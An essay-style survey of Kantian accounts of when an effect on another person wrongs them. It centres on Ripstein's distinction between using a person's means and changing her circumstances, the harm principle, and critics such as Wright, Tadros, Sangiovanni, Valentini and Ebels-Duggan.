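# When an effect on another person wrongs them: Kantian accounts of interference and side effects

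## The question and the Kantian ideas behind it

Kantian moral and political philosophy takes its principles from Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the German philosopher who held that people have moral standing because they can set and pursue their own ends. One question in this tradition is when an effect on another person wrongs them. Nearly everything people do affects others. Someone who rents a flat or accepts a job leaves one fewer for everybody else, but the disappointed applicants have no complaint against that person. They may have been harmed, in the sense that they are worse off. To wrong someone, however, is to violate a duty owed to that particular person, who can therefore complain. Kantians distinguish wrongs from mere harms mainly by how an action bears on another person's standing to choose, and much less by how bad its results are.

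Someone could spoil a neighbour's plan to make pancakes by buying the last carton of milk in the only open shop, or by taking the carton from the neighbour's fridge and leaving money for it on the kitchen table. In both cases the neighbour has her money and no pancakes. Her loss is the same, but only the person who takes her milk wrongs her. The shop case comes from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, whose book *Force and Freedom* (2009) builds a theory of wrongdoing on examples of this kind. Wright (2022), in *Kantian Freedom as “Purposiveness”*, quotes the case to dispute the theory.

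Whether an effect wrongs someone cannot depend only on whether it causes harm, because the harm is equal in the two cases. Other cases show that harm and wrong can each occur without the other. A firm that brings out a better product may ruin a competitor without wronging it. In another of Ripstein's examples, a dentist secretly fluoridates the teeth of a patient who campaigns against fluoride. This may do the teeth nothing but good, but the patient still has a complaint. Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, uses this point to criticize John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. He argues that the principle, read narrowly, leaves out a familiar class of wrongs that most liberals would want to prohibit.

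Foresight does not determine whether an effect wrongs someone either. The shopper may know about the pancakes and see that there is only one carton on the shelf, but buying it still does not wrong the neighbour. A friend who has come in to water the neighbour's plants, however, may carelessly assume that her milk has gone sour and pour it away. The friend foresees no loss to anybody, yet the neighbour has a complaint that she does not have against the shopper. Kant allowed for such cases in *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, where he called an unintentional breach of duty a fault (*culpa*) if it is nevertheless imputable, meaning attributable to someone as its author.

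The remaining candidate, that an effect wrongs someone if it frustrates a plan, fails for the same reason as harm did, because the shopper and the taker frustrate the same plan. It also misses thefts that frustrate no plan. If the neighbour had forgotten the carton and would have thrown it out on Monday, the taker would still have stolen her milk.

### Harming and wronging in Kant

Kant himself distinguished harming a person from wronging him. In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant attacked the view that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is in the house. Constant held that people owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant replied that Constant had confused an action that harms another (*nocet*) with an action that wrongs him (*laedit*). Suppose the householder cannot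 avoid answering and tells the truth, and the murderer finds the victim. On Kant's view, the truthful answer harms the victim by accident but does not wrong him. The householder was not free to choose, since Kant held that truthfulness is an unconditional duty, and the victim had no right to demand a lie for his own benefit.

The conclusion depends on the premise that the duty of truthfulness has no exceptions, which few readers will accept. The distinction between harming and wronging someone can hold without that premise. Whether the householder wronged the victim depends on what the victim could claim from the householder, and even a harm as great as death does not settle that. However, Kant also says that a lie to the murderer, who has no right to compel an answer, does not wrong the murderer but does wrong "men in general" because it weakens the trust on which contracts rest. This is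 a wider sense of "wrong" than the one in the milk example, where a particular person has the complaint.

### End, means, wish and choice

Kant set out the relevant vocabulary in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Citations give the volume and page of the standard German edition, so 6:384 is page 384 of volume six. An *end* is an object of free choice, and the thought of it moves a person to act to bring it about (6:384). The neighbour's end is pancakes. *Means* are whatever a person uses in pursuing an end. Only the means a person is entitled to use, namely their body, abilities and property, matter for questions about wronging. Everything else that success depends on is part of the person's circumstances, including what other people decide to do with their own means. The neighbour's means include the milk in the fridge, but the milk on the shelf is part of her circumstances.

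A person who desires something makes a *choice* if she is conscious that her action can produce it; otherwise she has only a *wish* (6:213). Ripstein's example is walking on the moon and being home in time for dinner, which anyone can wish for but nobody can choose. Similarly, someone with no milk at home, no open shop and nobody to borrow from can wish for pancakes this morning but cannot rationally choose to make them.

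These definitions matter because of how Kant describes right (*Recht*), his term for the part of morality that concerns what people may demand of one another and enforce. In *The Science of Right*, he lists three features of right (6:230). First, it concerns only outward relations between persons, in so far as one person's actions can directly or indirectly influence another. Second, it concerns how one person's choice relates to another's choice, while how an action relates to the other's wishes is a matter of kindness or unkindness. Third, it doesn't depend on what each party is trying to achieve. For example, when someone buys goods to resell, whether the buyer makes a profit doesn't affect the rightfulness of the sale. Love (2025), in *The Right to Freedom*, explains the second feature this way: an action is inconsistent with another person's rights if it undermines her making her own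 decisions, but not if it merely disappoints her.

Right concerns choices rather than wishes. People's choices can fit together if each person chooses only about what is hers to use. But when two people wish for the same carton, job or spouse, at least one wish must go unmet whatever anybody does, so wrongs would be unavoidable if right concerned wishes.

The distinction between wish and choice excludes complaints from people who would merely have liked some pancakes, but it does not by itself separate the shopper from the taker. For that, one also has to know whose milk it was. Before the shopper arrived, the neighbour had money in her purse and good reason to think the shop had milk. She had therefore made a choice in Kant's sense, and the shopper's purchase upset it. Wright raises this point against Ripstein, and it seems correct as far as it goes.

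### Three principles

The Universal Principle of Right (6:230) is Kant's general standard for outward conduct. An act meets this standard if it "can coexist with the freedom of every other under universal law", in the translation used in *Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2022). In other words, people may do whatever is compatible with everyone else having the same freedom under the same rules.

Everyone can have the freedom to buy what a shop has on sale, even though only one of them will get the last carton, but not everyone can have the freedom to take milk from other people's fridges and also keep control of their own. This assumes that the milk already belongs to the neighbour, and how things come to belong to anyone is a hard question for Kantians. Kant concludes that if an action of mine can coexist with everyone's freedom, anyone who hinders me in it does me a wrong. He also derives a licence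 to use force. Force hinders freedom, but force that stops a wrong is a hindrance to a hindrance, so it is consistent with freedom under universal law. The neighbour, or the police on her behalf, may therefore make the taker give back the milk, but she would do wrong if she wrenched the carton from the shopper at the till.

Kant thinks each person has only one right simply by being human, the innate right to freedom (6:237). He defines freedom as "independence from being constrained by another's choice", and each person has a right to it so far as it is compatible with the same independence for everyone else. Roughly, this means nobody is by nature under another person's command.

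The Kantian right to freedom gives each person authority over her own choices and over nobody else's, which is different from a right to be left alone. Love contrasts it with negative liberty, on which people are free to the extent that others do not prevent them from doing what they could otherwise do. If freedom is negative liberty, the shopper and the taker both reduce the neighbour's freedom, and a law against theft reduces the taker's, so a government must decide whose freedom to restrict for the sake of someone else's. On the Kantian conception, a law against assault, to take Love's example, removes no part of the attacker's right to freedom, because that right never included attacking people. Love accepts a drawback of this conception, which is that being free just is having one's rights respected. We therefore cannot first measure how free the neighbour is after each loss and then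 use that to determine which of the two people wronged her.

Kantians also disagree about what this freedom is. A chapter on two conceptions of freedom in Brecher and Hirsch (2025), *Law and Morality in Kant's Political Theory*, distinguishes two notions that are often both called freedom. One is a capacity, the power of choice directed at outer things such as bodies and objects. The other is a norm about how people's powers of choice may constrain one another, and the chapter reads the innate right as a statement of this norm. Flikschuh, in *Innate right in Kant*, similarly argues that an influential reading of the innate right as a basic right to free choice and action confuses Kant's external freedom with liberal, negative freedom. The dispute bears on side effects because someone who starts from the capacity will look at how an action affected the other person's ability to act, while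 someone who starts from the norm must ask what the agent owed that person before deciding whether the loss matters.

The Formula of Humanity comes from Kant's earlier *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), at 4:429. It requires each person to use humanity, whether in themselves or in anyone else, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here is the capacity to set ends and pursue them, so the formula amounts to a ban on using people as if they had no ends of their own.

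The word "merely" is essential. Every customer uses the shopkeeper as a means to getting milk, which is fine because the shopkeeper has agreed to sell and has his own purposes in selling. The idea recurs in *The Science of Right*, where the first duty on Kant's list is not to let others make a mere means of oneself. It is less clear how the formula applies to taking a neighbour's milk from the fridge. The taker uses the milk, and would be just as happy if the neighbour did not exist. The taking breaches the formula only if disposing of a person's things without asking is a way of disregarding her as someone with ends.

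### Right and virtue

Kant divides duties by whether others may enforce them. Guyer (2024), in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, accordingly treats right as the enforceable part of morality and ethics as the part that nobody may enforce. A duty of right can be met from any motive. For example, a person who performs a contract only for fear of a lawsuit has done everything the other party can demand. A duty of virtue, such as the duty to help others, is a duty to adopt an end, in this case their happiness. Kant argues that others cannot enforce it because they can force a person to do things but never to have an end (6:381).

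The shopper may therefore be morally at fault without wronging the neighbour in the sense that belongs to right. If he wanted the milk for one cup of tea and knew that her children were waiting for breakfast, taking it was unkind. She may think less of him, but she is not entitled to make him hand over the carton. This would be true even if he took it out of spite. Kant says that I may wish in my heart to infringe someone's freedom without doing that person this kind of wrong, so long as I do not infringe it by my outward action (6:231).

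The boundary is not always clear. Kant describes a servant who agrees to a year's wages and is paid at the end of the year in coin that has lost value. The servant is worse off than either party expected, but Kant holds that he has no claim in strict right, because the contract did not cover the loss and a judge would have no definite basis for a ruling. Kant still treats the complaint as a matter of right, but assigns it to equity, "a dumb goddess", which has no power to compel. He draws a similar distinction among untruths. Merely telling others an untruth leaves them free to believe it or not and is not a lie in the legal sense, whereas falsely alleging a contract in order to deprive someone of what is his is such a lie (6:238).

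### Intended and foreseen effects

An agent *intends* an effect if she aims at it, either as her end or as a means to her end. She merely *foresees* an effect if she expects it but does not aim at it, and it is then a side effect of what she does. A rough test is whether her plan would fail if the effect did not occur. If the neighbour had found some milk after all, the shopper's plan would not have suffered, so her spoiled breakfast was a side effect. If he had bought the milk to spoil her breakfast, his plan would have failed.

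This distinction matters a good deal to defenders of double effect, who hold that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to aim at it. But the taker does not aim at the spoiled breakfast either. He intends to take the carton because he wants milk, and the loss of the pancakes is as much a side effect of the theft as it was of the purchase. So one has to specify an effect before one can say whether it was intended.

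Kant himself draws the line differently. He calls a breach of duty intentional, and so a crime (*dolus*), when the agent is conscious that it is a breach. By that definition, someone who knowingly violates a duty to another person acts intentionally even if he does not aim at the resulting damage.

Kantians have proposed several tests for telling wrongs from mere effects, and these can give different answers. One is to ask whose means the action affected, which easily separates the fridge case from the shop case. A second is to ask whether the agent used a person merely as a means, which is harder to apply to a thief who never meets the owner. A third is to ask whether the result is imputable to the agent, which becomes important when a long chain of events or someone else's decision lies between the action and the loss. A fourth is to ask whether the plans of everyone involved are consistent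 with one another. The shop case is a problem for this last test, because two people who both plan to buy the last carton cannot both succeed, yet neither wrongs the other by trying.

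## Taking over a person's means versus changing their circumstances

The question of whose means an action affected comes mainly from Ripstein. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* he used it to say what the state may forbid, and in *Force and Freedom* he made it central to his reading of Kant. On this account, a person wrongs someone by using what is hers without her permission or by destroying it. Anything else he does, however bad it is for her, only changes the circumstances in which she chooses.

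### Ripstein's argument

The argument starts by defining a person as independent if she decides which ends her means will serve and nobody else decides this for her. Ripstein calls the capacity to decide this "purposiveness", in passages that Wright quotes and discusses at length. Independence has little to do with how much a person can achieve. Someone with a bad back and forty pounds in the bank is independent if no one else directs how she uses her body and money. A slave in comfortable quarters is not independent, because he works for purposes that his master sets.

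Ripstein observes that nobody can be independent of all the effects of other people's choices unless the others give up some of their freedom. If a commuter had a right to the spot on the platform where she hoped to stand, everyone else there would need her permission to move. A right to independence that everybody can have at once must therefore protect something narrower than a person's plans. Ripstein proposes that it protects her control over her own means.

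He then argues that there are only two ways to violate this right. One is to use a person's means (Ripstein often says "usurp") for purposes she has not adopted. The other is to injure them, either by damaging them or by physically preventing her from using them. If someone handcuffs a pianist or breaks her fingers, she cannot choose to play or to do anything else that takes two working hands. Ripstein thinks that use is the more basic wrong. The patient whose dentist secretly fluoridates his teeth has a complaint although his teeth are no worse, so not every such complaint is about damage. Even when the pianist's hands are damaged, Ripstein thinks the wrong is mainly that someone else decided what would happen to them.

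Everything else counts as a change of circumstances. Ripstein's examples include refusing to work with someone, selling a product that competes with hers, damaging one's own property when she relies on it, and taking down one's own fence so that the wind reaches her land. He notes that common legal doctrines deny compensation in such cases even when the loss is large. Suppose the pianist practises on a piano that belongs to her landlord, who has never promised her the use of it. If he chops it up for firewood, she is as unable to play as if he had broken her fingers. On Ripstein's account, breaking her fingers would wrong her, but destroying the piano does not, because the piano was his.

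Ripstein wants this result because it helps him answer an old objection to theories of justice that start from equal freedom. He traces the objection to the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later restated it. It holds that the idea of liberty does not determine its own limits. One person's liberty to make noise conflicts with another's liberty to sleep, so a theory has to rank liberties or weigh them against other values, and that ranking or weighing then determines what is just. Ripstein replies that the conflict arises only if freedom is the ability to achieve one's purposes unhindered. If freedom is instead deciding how to use one's own means, nobody's freedom includes the use of anybody else's means, and one person's freedom need not conflict with another's.

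The legal philosopher John Gardner questions the argument's first step in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, which discusses Ripstein's later book *Private Wrongs* (2016), where Ripstein writes of authority instead of sovereignty. Gardner points out that even if no one else is generally in charge of a person, it does not follow that she is in charge of herself, since perhaps nobody is. Ripstein avoids the problem by limiting his claim to a person's relations with others. Having authority over one's body and property means being able to permit and forbid what other people do with them. A surgeon who cuts into the pianist's hand does much the same thing physically as an attacker with a knife, and on this account the difference is that she gave the surgeon permission.

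### The nap and the harm principle

In Ripstein's best-known example, a stranger lets himself into a woman's house with a key he has made while she is at work. He spreads his own sheets over hers, naps for an hour in a hairnet and leaves everything as he found it. She never learns of it. He has used her house and bed for his own purpose without asking, so on Ripstein's account he has wronged her and the state may forbid what he did. But it is hard to say how he has harmed her, because the mattress is no more worn and none of her plans has gone wrong.

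The harm principle allows the state to forbid only what harms others, so it seems to leave the stranger free to nap. A Millian might answer that he harms the woman by setting back her interest in controlling who sleeps in her bed. But this harm is just the unauthorized use itself, so the answer comes close to giving up the principle. Appealing to the distress she would feel if she found out does not help much either. She would be distressed because a stranger had used her bed without her permission, so her distress depends on the wrong and cannot be what makes the nap wrong. She might feel just as bad on learning that a rival had got the job she wanted, though the rival would not have wronged her.

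Ripstein draws his alternative from Mill, who writes a few sentences after introducing the harm principle that "over his body and mind, the individual is sovereign". *Beyond the Harm Principle* takes the name "sovereignty principle" from this passage and argues that anyone who accepts this sovereignty has to abandon the harm principle. Ripstein does not expect counterexamples to displace such a venerable principle unless there is a better one to replace it. He proposes the sovereignty principle because it covers the nap and still gives the state only a narrow ground for using force.

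How strongly the nap counts against the harm principle depends on which version of the principle is meant. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, complains that the literature contains many principles under that name and that many of the standard objections apply to only some of them. Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, separates two versions. According to the first, it is wrong to criminalize conduct that is not harmful. According to the second, it is wrong to criminalize conduct if doing so does not prevent harm. The nap is a counterexample to the first version, but much less clearly to the second. If anyone were allowed to enter any empty house provided he tidied up afterwards, burglars could more easily explain their presence, and householders would spend more on locks. A general ban on entering other people's houses prevents these harms, even if this particular stranger caused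 none.

The political philosopher Colin Bird replied to Ripstein along these lines. In *Harm versus Sovereignty*, Bird (2007) takes Mill's principle to allow interference (in the ordinary sense of any hindrance) even with an act that harms only the agent, so long as the aim is to prevent some other harm and not to protect him from himself. On this reading, the principle limits the state's reasons for interfering and does not make any class of acts immune. Mill's wording supports this. In a passage quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Incompleteness of the Harm Principle*, he says that "the only purpose for which power can be rightfully exercised" over people against their will is to prevent harm to others. A state that bans trespass to prevent burglary has the right sort of purpose.

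A supporter of Ripstein can grant all this and still think that it gives the wrong reason. The woman's complaint is that the stranger slept in her bed, but on the argument from burglary, his nap is an offence because of what other intruders might do. In a town where intruders were all careful nappers and nobody stole or worried, the case for the ban would lapse, yet it seems that a householder who came home early could still tell the man to get out. A Millian could accept this too, and add that the harm principle is a theory only of when the state may use force, not of who wrongs whom. The Millian can consistently accept Ripstein's account of wronging and reject only his conclusion about the state.

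Other defenders value the harm principle mainly as a protection against legal moralism, the view that the state may punish conduct simply because it is immoral. Ribeiro (2018), in *A Pluralist Case for the Harm Principle*, begins by asking whether the law may stop people from doing things that harm nobody else but that others regard as wrong. Mill and Ripstein agree on most of the usual examples. A man who gets drunk alone at home uses nobody else's means, so the sovereignty principle protects him too. The nap is harder for Ribeiro's side to handle, because it is harmless but nearly everyone regards it as wrong. Anyone who wants to ban it without accepting legal moralism must explain how it differs from getting drunk alone. The obvious explanation is Ripstein's, that the nap wrongs a particular person.

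Tadros concedes that sovereignty explains cases that harm cannot, such as interference with acts of self-sacrifice. If a woman is about to give a kidney to a stranger and her brother locks her in her room until it is too late, he has wronged her, even though he may well have left her better off. But Tadros rejects sovereignty as a complete account, because it lets the state prevent harm only when the harm interferes with someone's sovereignty. This is a serious problem for those who have no capacity for sovereignty. A newborn baby does not yet set ends, so it is hard to see how cruelty to the baby could be wrong because it takes over the baby's means. Tadros also finds it odd that Ripstein thinks touching an unconscious person co-opts her powers, since someone in a coma lacks the power to do anything.

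Ripstein's supporters can fairly answer that a patient in a coma keeps authority over her body even though she cannot exercise it until she wakes, just as the owner of the bed kept her authority over it while she was at work. They could also say that adults hold a newborn's authority in trust until the child can use it. This answer is harder to extend to a human being who has never set an end and never will, and here Tadros seems right that harm must count in its own right. He concludes that the limits of the criminal law rest on two independent ideas, harm and interference with sovereignty.

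*Sovereignty and Consent* (2023), a chapter in the book *Enforcing Morality*, arrives at a similar position. Defenders of the harm principle often appeal to personal sovereignty to decide where the principle applies, and critics object that sovereignty could then decide everything, making the harm principle unnecessary. The chapter replies that the two principles complement each other and that neither has priority. It also argues that sovereignty has limits, in a discussion of the old legal maxim that nobody harms or wrongs a person by doing what she consents to. Ripstein's account relies on something close to that maxim, because a nap with the owner's permission is no wrong. If a person's consent cannot make some things acceptable, then her authority over her own means does not settle every question about what others may do to her.

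Even if we accept that the napper wrongs the owner, we can ask why her decisions should have so much authority. In *Private Wrongs*, Ripstein holds that there is no independent fact about what others should do with a person's body or property that her decisions could get right or wrong. Her decisions determine what others may do. Gardner replies that this authority still needs a justification, given how foolishly people can use it. They leave good houses empty, or get a giant squid tattooed across their whole face. He suggests that a system of wide authority for owners may be justified because people on the whole make better use of things under it than they would under other systems, much as one might defend democracy as the least bad way of limiting misrule. If Gardner is right, the napper wrongs the owner by ignoring her authority, but she has that authority because of the good the system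 does. The nap then counts against theories that look for harm in each individual act, but not against theories that look for benefits in the rules as a whole.

A walker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard uses the owner's means without permission, just as the napper does. In *The Trouble with Trespass*, Oberdiek (2024) argues that trespass has too few exceptions compared with battery, the wrong of unpermitted bodily contact, so the law protects things more strongly than persons. He concludes that people who enter another's property out of necessity should not be liable to the owner. This argument does not excuse the napper, who could have slept at home. But if Oberdiek is right about the walker, unauthorized use does not always make someone liable, and we cannot tell when it does from the distinction between means and circumstances alone.

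### Changes that leave means useless

The nap example supports Ripstein's claim that using a person's means can wrong her even if it leaves her no worse off. Wright attacks his other claim, that changing her circumstances does not wrong her even if it leaves her much worse off. Ripstein illustrates this claim with a woman who raises seedlings on a strip of land sheltered from the wind by her neighbour's fence. The neighbour takes the fence down and the seedlings die. Ripstein holds that he has not wronged her, because she still has her land and still decides what to do with it.

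Wright argues that this verdict does not follow from Ripstein's definition of freedom. A person can choose an end, rather than just wish for it, only if she takes her means to be sufficient. Whether they are sufficient usually depends on conditions she does not control, such as shelter from the wind. The grower could choose to raise seedlings on that strip while the fence stood, but now she can only wish to. Her capacity to choose has shrunk, although nobody has touched anything of hers. The definition is therefore too broad, since it would make the neighbour's rightful act a violation of her freedom.

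If her end was to raise these seedlings on this strip, she can no longer choose it, even though she can still grow something somewhere. Losing the fence would not have frustrated an end as general as that. Ripstein sometimes writes as if the person had not yet chosen an end, describing her means as useless for a purpose she "would have set". Wright considers whether this phrasing suggests a better definition, on which a person stays free as long as she could have chosen the end if the necessary means had been available. Wright rejects it because anybody can choose anything in that sense, which makes choosing indistinguishable from wishing.

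Wright argues that Ripstein's examples persuade because readers make unstated assumptions about who is entitled to what. Different assumptions would change the verdict. If the grower had bought a right to the fence's shelter, her neighbour would wrong her by removing it, although the seedlings would die whether or not she had that right. Wright gives the example of someone who may be entitled to find milk at the only local shop that sells fresh food. Conversely, people are not always entitled to use all the means they have.

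A defender's best reply is to agree that freedom is not an ability, or at least not one that grows and shrinks with a person's prospects. In drawing the distinction, Ripstein writes that someone whose circumstances have changed is "still the one who gets to determine" how her means will be used. This claim about who decides is true of the grower on her windy strip and false of the woman whose bed the stranger slept in, even though he did not reduce her options. The reply fits the version of Kantian freedom that Love defends, on which whether a person is free is the same question as whether others have respected her rights. It also meets the charge that the definition is too broad. But it defines freedom by what belongs to whom, and Wright objects that freedom then cannot determine what belongs to whom without circularity. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how anything comes to belong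 to anyone.

### Threats

Wright also thinks Ripstein's definition is too narrow, because it leaves out threats. If a man with a pistol orders someone to dance and the person obeys, the gunman has clearly wronged the dancer but has not injured him, since the gun was never fired. Ripstein therefore has to classify the threat as a use of the dancer's powers, and he explains use as one person deciding another's purposes for him.

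Kant holds that others can force a person to act but cannot force him to have an end, and Wright turns this premise against Ripstein. A man who dances at gunpoint has the end of staying alive, and he dances as a means to it. Ripstein also cannot say that the gunman chooses the dancer's action, if not his end, because Kant holds that every action has an end the agent himself has set. A prouder man might refuse to dance and be shot. Wright then changes the example so that the gunman orders the man to shoot somebody else or die. If the man shoots and later pleads that he had no choice, he is offering an excuse that may reduce his punishment, not claiming that somebody else made the decision to shoot.

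Wright's explanation is that the threat wrongfully restricts the options the victim believes he has. Ripstein cannot easily adopt this explanation, because he says that merely narrowing someone's options is not a wrong. If he adopted it, he would also have to look at how an act alters a person's possible purposes to decide whether it wrongs him, which the distinction between means and purposes was meant to avoid.

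A defender can answer that the gunman offers the man something he was already entitled to, an unharmed body, in return for a dance. A nightclub owner who tells a customer to dance or go home also narrows his options, and he may dance just as reluctantly, but she is setting terms for the use of her own floor. The difference between a wrongful threat and a hard bargain can therefore still depend on whose means the speaker proposes to dispose of. Love treats threats similarly, holding that laws against threatening people with physical injury take nothing from freedom of expression, because that freedom never included a right to "usurp control of others' decision-making" by threatening to violate their rights over their bodies.

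The answer keeps Ripstein's verdict but gives up his explanation. The gunman makes the dancer dance in exchange for something that was already the dancer's, but he does not choose the dancer's end. Wright could describe this exchange as a wrongful restriction of options without changing much. The answer is also harder to apply if the pistol is empty and the gunman knows it. He then cannot shoot anyone, and the man dances because of a false belief. A defender can reply that the gunman still claims an authority over the man's body that he does not have, but claiming authority isn't yet using anything, so the defender also has to say which ways of influencing a decision amount to taking it over.

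### Manipulation, enticement and persuasion

The political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni challenges Ripstein on this question. A person can get others to act in ways that serve her interests by coercing them, but also by lying, coaxing, enchanting, persuading, manipulating, selectively disclosing information and inducing weakness of will. The state has to decide which of these to forbid. Ripstein's criterion is whether the action subjects another person's will to one's own choice or merely affects the context in which she acts. Sangiovanni argues that the idea of independence cannot support this criterion on its own.

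Suppose a dealer wants a piano that is worth far more than its owner realizes. He might point out that she never plays it and could use the money. He might lay the cash on the table the day before her holiday, because he has heard that she is impulsive. He might keep quiet about what the piano is worth, tell her that it is worthless, or drug her tea. In each case she signs the receipt and appears to give permission. If her permission is valid, the dealer has used nothing of hers without it, and if it is not, he has taken her piano. We can therefore apply Ripstein's distinction only once we know whether her permission is valid, which is what we wanted the distinction to help us decide.

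Some of these cases are easy. Love counts drugging someone without her consent as a wrongful inhibition of her capacity for choice, so the dealer who tampers with the tea injures the owner's ability to think, which is one of her means. The dealer who argues with her gives her considerations that she can reject. Kantians usually say that the lie wrongs her because she has not agreed to what he is really doing. The silence and the well-timed cash are harder. The cash belongs to the dealer, so putting it on the table changes only her circumstances, but he does it to bypass her judgment. Both descriptions are accurate, and asking whose means are involved does not help.

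Ripstein answers Sangiovanni and three other reviewers in *Form and Matter in Kantian Political Philosophy* (2012). He accepts that Kantian rights are partly indeterminate but denies that this causes problems for his account. Love's example of the rules of the road can illustrate this position. Nothing in the innate right to freedom tells drivers to keep left or right, but once a democratic legislature has picked a side, each driver has a duty to use it. A legislature could similarly decide how much a buyer must disclose. The comparison is imperfect because it hardly matters which side people drive on, while it matters a good deal to the owner of the piano whether dealers have to tell her what it is worth. Legislators would need reasons for their decision about disclosure, and the natural ones concern people's interests, such as not losing valuable things through ignorance and profiting from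 what they have taken the trouble to find out.

Love does not object to this. When citizens decide where to put streetlamps, they weigh safety against light pollution. Rights result from that weighing but are not among the things weighed. Interests can therefore shape the law without being what a right fundamentally is, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks a Kantian state must ignore them. It still leaves open whether the dealer who kept quiet wronged the owner if no law covered the matter. Either there is no answer, or it must come from something other than independence. Sangiovanni's objection seems correct for cases of this sort, but the distinction is still useful because it separates the drugged tea from the honest argument.

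### Drawing a stranger

It can be unclear what counts as using a person's means, even when nobody is trying to influence anyone. *Freedom and Force* (2018) reviews a collection of the same name, in which eight critics discuss Ripstein's theory and he replies. The review concentrates on the problematic role of individual choice in the theory. One difficulty of this kind arises when a man in a park draws a picture of a woman he doesn't know, who is reading on a bench. It is unclear whether he uses her means or only something in the circumstances they share.

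A person's body is the plainest example of her means, and someone who draws her without asking makes something for his own purposes out of the way she looks. Like the napper, he leaves her no worse off, and like the owner of the bed, she may never know. If this is enough to count as using her, he wrongs her. But then so does anyone who enjoys the sight of her front garden from the pavement, which hardly anybody would accept.

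Ripstein's supporters might say that using a person's means requires taking control of those means, and that no one has taken control of the reading woman's body, since she goes on reading and it does only what she decides. But the woman whose bed the stranger slept in also did everything she had decided to do that day, and she had no plans for the bed before the evening. If he still used her bed, then a person can use another's means without overriding any decision she has actually made.

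Physical contact looks like a more promising test of use. It gives the right result in the park, because the napper lay on the bed, whereas the man in the park used his own eyes and pencil, and nobody owns the light reflected from the woman's face. However, the gunman did not touch the dancer either, so a Kantian who adopts this test needs another account of threats. Contact would also be the wrong test if a company put the woman's face on a billboard to sell slimming pills, since many people would say the company was using her even if it never came near her.

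One could hold that she has authority over advertisements that show her face but not over pencil sketches of it, and many legal systems draw roughly this line. But then we must know what she is entitled to control before we can say whether the man in the park used her means, so we cannot resolve an open question about her entitlements by asking whether he used them.

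## Who decides what belongs to whom

Ripstein holds that all of a person's entitlements follow from one right, the innate right to freedom, so he cannot take them as given. Soon after *Force and Freedom* appeared, Laura Valentini and Kyla Ebels-Duggan objected that nobody can say what this freedom is without already knowing who is entitled to what.

### The circle

Valentini, in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom* (2012), finds five claims in Ripstein's book that together form a circle. Slightly simplified, they are:

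1. All of a person's other rights rest on her right to freedom.
2. The right to freedom is a right to be independent of other people's choices.
3. A person is independent if she can use her own means for her own purposes and nobody else is in a position to stop her.
4. Her own means and purposes are the ones she has a right to.
5. The right to freedom is therefore a right to use what she has a right to use, for purposes she has a right to pursue.

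Ripstein wanted to derive rights from freedom from interference. To do that, we would have to work out from the idea of freedom whether the milk in the fridge belongs to the neighbour, but we can work out only that taking it would violate her freedom if she has a right to it. The derivation is circular because what counts as interference depends on what is hers, which depends on her rights.

Ripstein could break the circle by saying that a person's means are whatever she physically possesses. Valentini thinks this would be worse. Police who catch a thief leaving with a television stop him from using something he possesses for his own purposes, yet hardly anyone believes that they violate his right to freedom. This definition would also imply that people are entitled to whatever they possess, however they got it. And since people's ends conflict, no society could exist in which everyone pursued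 their ends unhindered.

Valentini thinks Ripstein's examples hide the circularity because they rely on entitlements that most readers accept. In one example, Sam opens a shop next to John's and draws away his customers by charging less, which Ripstein holds does not wrong John. Valentini replies that this is true only if people are entitled to whatever they gain by free exchange, no matter how things turn out. The political philosopher John Rawls denied this, because he thought the state must regulate markets and correct their results when inequalities become excessive. A follower of Rawls and a follower of Ripstein could therefore agree on everything Sam did, and that John should be independent, but still disagree about whether John has a complaint.

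Ebels-Duggan (2011), in *Arthur Ripstein Force and Freedom*, finds the same difficulty in Ripstein's defence of property. Kant assumes that it must be possible for people to own things other than their bodies. Ripstein defends this assumption by arguing that when one person owns a spade, nobody else loses anything that was already theirs. Ebels-Duggan answers that a society without property takes nothing from anyone either. If people there could use a spade only while holding it, nobody would lose a spade that was hers, because no spade would be anyone's. So we cannot choose between the two societies by asking which one lets people control their own means.

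The choice matters to everyone else who might want the spade. The chapter on two conceptions of freedom in Brecher and Hirsch points out that, for Kant, calling an object mine imposes on everyone else a duty to leave it alone, which they would not otherwise have (6:253). Kantians usually say that only a state can settle who has such claims. Ebels-Duggan thinks this makes the problem worse, because any division of property would then secure everyone's freedom, provided that the state enforced it. This would seem to include a division that gave all the farmland to one family.

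### The surrounded landowner

Suppose a beekeeper owns a cottage on an acre surrounded by four farms, with no road. The farmers never touch her hives or set foot on her acre, but none of them will let her cross their land. Ripstein argues that a state must provide public roads to prevent this. In his view, private ownership of all the surrounding land closes off every purpose that involves dealing with other people by agreement, not just some particular purpose of hers. He adds that being one's own master includes being able to associate with anyone who is willing, so a neighbour who could decide whom she associates with would be her master.

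Ebels-Duggan replies that the beekeeper can still deal with other people, since she can sell honey to the farmers over the hedge. She cannot reach anyone beyond them because the farmers will not let her use their land. Similarly, the neighbour in the pancake case could not make breakfast because the shopper had bought the last carton of milk. Ripstein thinks the neighbour has lost nothing that was hers. The beekeeper has lost nothing that was hers either, since she never had a right to walk across the farms. If the shopper does no wrong, it is hard to see how the farmers do.

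Japa Pallikkathayil, another philosopher in the Kantian tradition, agrees with Ebels-Duggan about this case and contrasts it with one in which a parent forbids a child to see certain friends. The parent claims authority over whom the child sees, whereas the farmers claim no such authority over the beekeeper and might not mind if her friends arrived by balloon.

Ripstein defines independence by who controls a person's means, not by how much she can do with them. The difference in scale between the cases should therefore not matter, even though the shopper spoils one breakfast while the farmers cut the beekeeper off from nearly everyone. If scale does matter, the woman whose seedlings died when the fence came down can reasonably ask why her smaller loss does not count.

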